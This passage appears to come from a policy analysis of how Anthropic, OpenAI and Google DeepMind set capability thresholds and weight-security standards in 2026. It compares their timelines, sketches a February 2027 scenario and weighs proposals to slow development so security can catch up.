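The April change removed an ambiguity that readers had pointed out. Researchers who work twice as fast will not necessarily double the pace of progress, because they may run out of computing power or good ideas.

The May change is more debatable. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a well-supported team make weapons far deadlier than Covid-19. Under version 3.3, it must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that halved the time needed for every step without being able to replace the specialist might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. Mowshowitz accepts that expert replacement is the main danger but worries about looking only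 at that. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the new threshold.

Under version 3.4, a model meets the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if progress becomes twice as fast as both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

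The July revision covers the case where AI speeds up research only enough to offset the slowdown as easy ideas run out. Suppose AI progress used to run at one unit a year without help from AI, and the unaided rate has since fallen to 0.4. If AI tools multiply that rate by 2.5, it returns to 1. AI has then more than doubled the pace people could now manage alone, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because if the two effects keep cancelling out, progress stays steady instead of continuing to accelerate.

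That is a good reason if the danger is a runaway loop, but a poor one for deciding how well to guard the weights, because a thief would get the model without the slowdown. A government a few years behind may still have plenty of easy ideas to use, so its unaided rate could still be 1, and the stolen model would raise it to 2.5. The measure Anthropic rejected in July is therefore a better guide to what a state would gain from a theft.

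Some evidence supports the suspicion that Anthropic was moving the threshold. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for a report in which, by METR's calculation, the company came within a few hundredths of the threshold. Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, shortly before it first applied. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to change a rule when they are about to trigger it.

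But Anthropic published each change, and its August Risk Report has a section on each of the reworded thresholds. More importantly, the company declared the research threshold met only four months after narrowing it, which would be strange if it were trying to avoid that result.

The declaration also required much less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding would have required ASL-4 security that did not exist, and so perhaps a long pause. Under version 3.4, it mostly required work that was already under way. This supports Karnofsky's argument that people judge a threshold more honestly when crossing it doesn't threaten the company. It also means that Anthropic became more candid by dropping most of the measures the threshold was supposed to trigger.

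### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI reached a threshold with heavier consequences two months before Anthropic. Axios reported in mid-August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. On 1 September OpenAI stopped trying to rule it out and designated Astra Critical, which made the model subject to the company's rule on halting development.

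OpenAI later judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra, with encryption and tighter access controls for the weights but apparently no published Critical standard. Encryption and access rules are software, which a determined company can change in weeks, but it can't put up a shielded building or get a new generation of chips that quickly. If OpenAI's security was around SL3 in the summer, nothing it added between August and the release could have raised it to SL4 unless it had started the slower work years earlier. The December ratings, which put OpenAI at or just below SL3, suggest it had not started that early.

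This is the clearest test so far of a top-tier rule, and the rule had some effect. OpenAI admitted that its model was in the most dangerous category, delayed it and strengthened its protection. Releasing the model with good filters may also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But the halt lasted, at most, until OpenAI was satisfied with its own measures. The model can attack well-protected systems, and a leading intelligence agency could probably defeat the security that protects it.

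If theft had been OpenAI's main concern, it would have had little reason to publish a stricter standard. The framework did not require one, and OpenAI would have had to choose between a demanding standard that kept Astra off the market for years and a weak one that drew criticism.

### The dates side by side

| Date | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic finds its lower research threshold hard to rule out | ASL-3, which does not cover states that target the company |
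| 15 July 2026 | AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by slightly less than a factor of 2 | Still ASL-3 |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra Critical | No published Critical standard |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic declares its research threshold met, on expected progress | |
| 4 December 2026 | | Press reports put both companies at or just below SL3 |
| 1 January 2027 | | Anthropic's monitoring goal falls due |
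| Early 2027 | Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate large research teams | |
| 1 July 2027 | | Anthropic's main hardening goal falls due |
| Early 2028 to early 2029 | | SL4, if Anthropic started in earnest from SL3 in February 2026 |
| 2028 or 2029 | | SL5, on an optimistic view and with government help |

Anthropic lists the goals it expects to have mostly finished by the time its systems can automate research, including the experimental security projects and the central monitoring. The list does not include the hardening work, its only other goal devoted to security. Anthropic therefore seems to accept that its systems may be able to automate research before the hardening work is mostly finished.

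Given these dates, a model that automates research in early 2027 would exist for about half a year before the hardening deadline and for one to two years before SL4. If the model doubles the pace of progress, those one to two years would bring as much progress as two to four years at the previous pace. By the end of that period, the model at risk of theft would be far more capable than the one that first crossed the threshold.

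The capability dates could slip. Anthropic calls early 2027 plausible rather than likely, and automating the last few parts of research may take much longer than automating the first. A one-year delay would almost close the gap if the security work stayed on schedule. But Anthropic has not published a schedule for SL4, so there is little reason to expect the security to arrive early.

### One model in February 2027

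Suppose that in February 2027 a company finishes a model that can do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at about the same cost. The company plans to use the model only for its own research, and the company's security is close to SL3. The table shows what Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies would each require in this case.

| Policy | What it requires | What the company decides for itself |
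|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (withdrawn) | At least ASL-4; until then, probably no further training or use | Whether progress will double; what ASL-4 consists of; whether a careless rival justifies less |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own plans, a published risk analysis and outside review; a delay only in some competitive situations | Whether it is clearly ahead; whether its rivals are careful; whether its safety argument is strong |
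| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | SL4, or security that it otherwise judges adequate | Whether lower security is adequate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If the model is Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified a standard and has sufficient safeguards | Whether the model is Critical; what counts as sufficient |

Anthropic's old policy is the strictest as written. In February 2027, SL4 would still be one to two years away, so the company would have to stop using its best model for that long, or delete it. It would be surprising if any company did this voluntarily while its rivals kept working, and the policy gave Anthropic's leaders several ways to decide that they didn't have to.

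Under the current policy, Anthropic would probably not have to wait. One duty to delay applies if every rival with a similar model has contained the risk, but the December ratings suggest that OpenAI has not. The other applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, which would be hard to get because rivals keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model posed significantly greater risks than those it had already discussed publicly. If its case rested largely on the risk from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the next Risk Report. Anthropic could use the model in the meantime.

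Google DeepMind's policy would let it accept SL3 as adequate if its rivals protected similar models no better. The policy would also let it decide that a model this valuable needed SL4 whatever its rivals did, in which case it would have to stop and wait.

OpenAI might never reach its own Critical threshold. A model meets it by being a better research scientist than any human or by making progress five times faster for several months. Many copies of a merely competent model could replace a company's entire staff without passing the first test, and the model would count as High until it passed the second. If OpenAI did call the model Critical, the halt would apply, but Astra shows that such a halt can end long before the security reaches SL4.

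So under all three current policies, the company could keep using the model at SL3 without breaking any rule. A few executives would make that decision, knowing that the model could put them far ahead of everyone else.

The company would have better choices than stopping for two years or carrying on as before. It could keep the weights at one or two sites, give only a few dozen people access to them, and tightly limit the data leaving the systems that run the model. This would fall short of SL4 because the company would still lack the required chips, buildings and vetting, but a state would have to work harder and longer to steal the weights. None of the three current policies specifically requires these measures.

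### Why holding back a release does not stop a thief

Developers have increasingly withheld powerful models from release. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. This keeps criminals from using the models through customer accounts, but attackers could still steal the weights, which exist once a model is trained, even if it is never released.

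An unreleased model may also get plenty of use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. For this work, copies of the weights must run on connected machines, where employees and AI agents send them requests all day. Mowshowitz writes that it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2, which Anthropic still protects only at ASL-3.

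Holding back a release reduces the number of sites from which the weights could be stolen. If a public model runs at 30 sites, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of a theft from at least one site is about 26 per cent. If the company keeps the model at three sites for its own use, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A state would concentrate on the weakest site, so the real benefit is probably smaller, though still worthwhile.

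On the other hand, the model becomes more attractive to steal, because a government can't buy access to it. The thief would also have a model that almost nobody else has, including the defenders who might have used it to fix their software.

Withholding a model therefore improves security mainly if the company also uses it less. A copy on an isolated machine that a few people consult once a week is much easier to guard than one that writes most of the company's code. But a company that withholds a model because it is very good at research will want to use it more.

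### Slowing down to let security catch up

In autumn 2026 the leaders of both companies proposed ways to slow AI development. Their proposals cover much more than theft, but slowing development could give security teams some of the extra time they need.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation for frontier developers in November. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause.

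A single wait of 60 to 90 days would not be long enough to reach SL4. The earliest plausible date for SL4 is early 2028, about 450 days after the November declaration. To delay progress by that much, the industry would need five to eight such waits, one for each generation of models. A single wait is long enough to close known gaps, test the defences and move the new weights somewhere safer.

It would also make isolation much less disruptive. The main objection to isolating a model is that researchers want to use it every day. If the law already barred them from using it to build its successor for three months, the company would lose far less by keeping it on an isolated network for that time.

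A regulator with the power to block training could do more. It could stop a company from training a model likely to cross the research threshold until the company's weight security had passed an independent test. This requirement would apply to every developer under the regulator's authority, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for not promising SL4 on its own. For this to work, Amodei's proposal would have to include weak weight security among the risks that can justify a block.

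On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. This would be a deferred pledge that binds the whole industry. If "adequate safeguards" included SL4, every developer would need it to pass the limit, so none would fall behind by building it.

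The agreement would need a measure of ability that companies could not easily manipulate. OpenAI suggested using how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay under a limit based on it and still build a model that states would badly want to steal.

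Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. None of these measures shows how hard the weights would be to steal. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems comparable to what its own risk teams have, so they could check its security if asked. Anthropic has promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of development, or explain why it hasn't, by 15 January 2027.

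A slowdown also creates a security risk that its supporters need to plan for. Stolen weights normally lose value as better models appear, but if the leading developers agree to stop at a certain level, their existing models stay at the frontier, and worth stealing, for longer. A government outside the agreement could copy one, ignore the limit and train it further while everyone else waited. A slowdown would help most if companies used the first weeks of it to secure the weights they already had.
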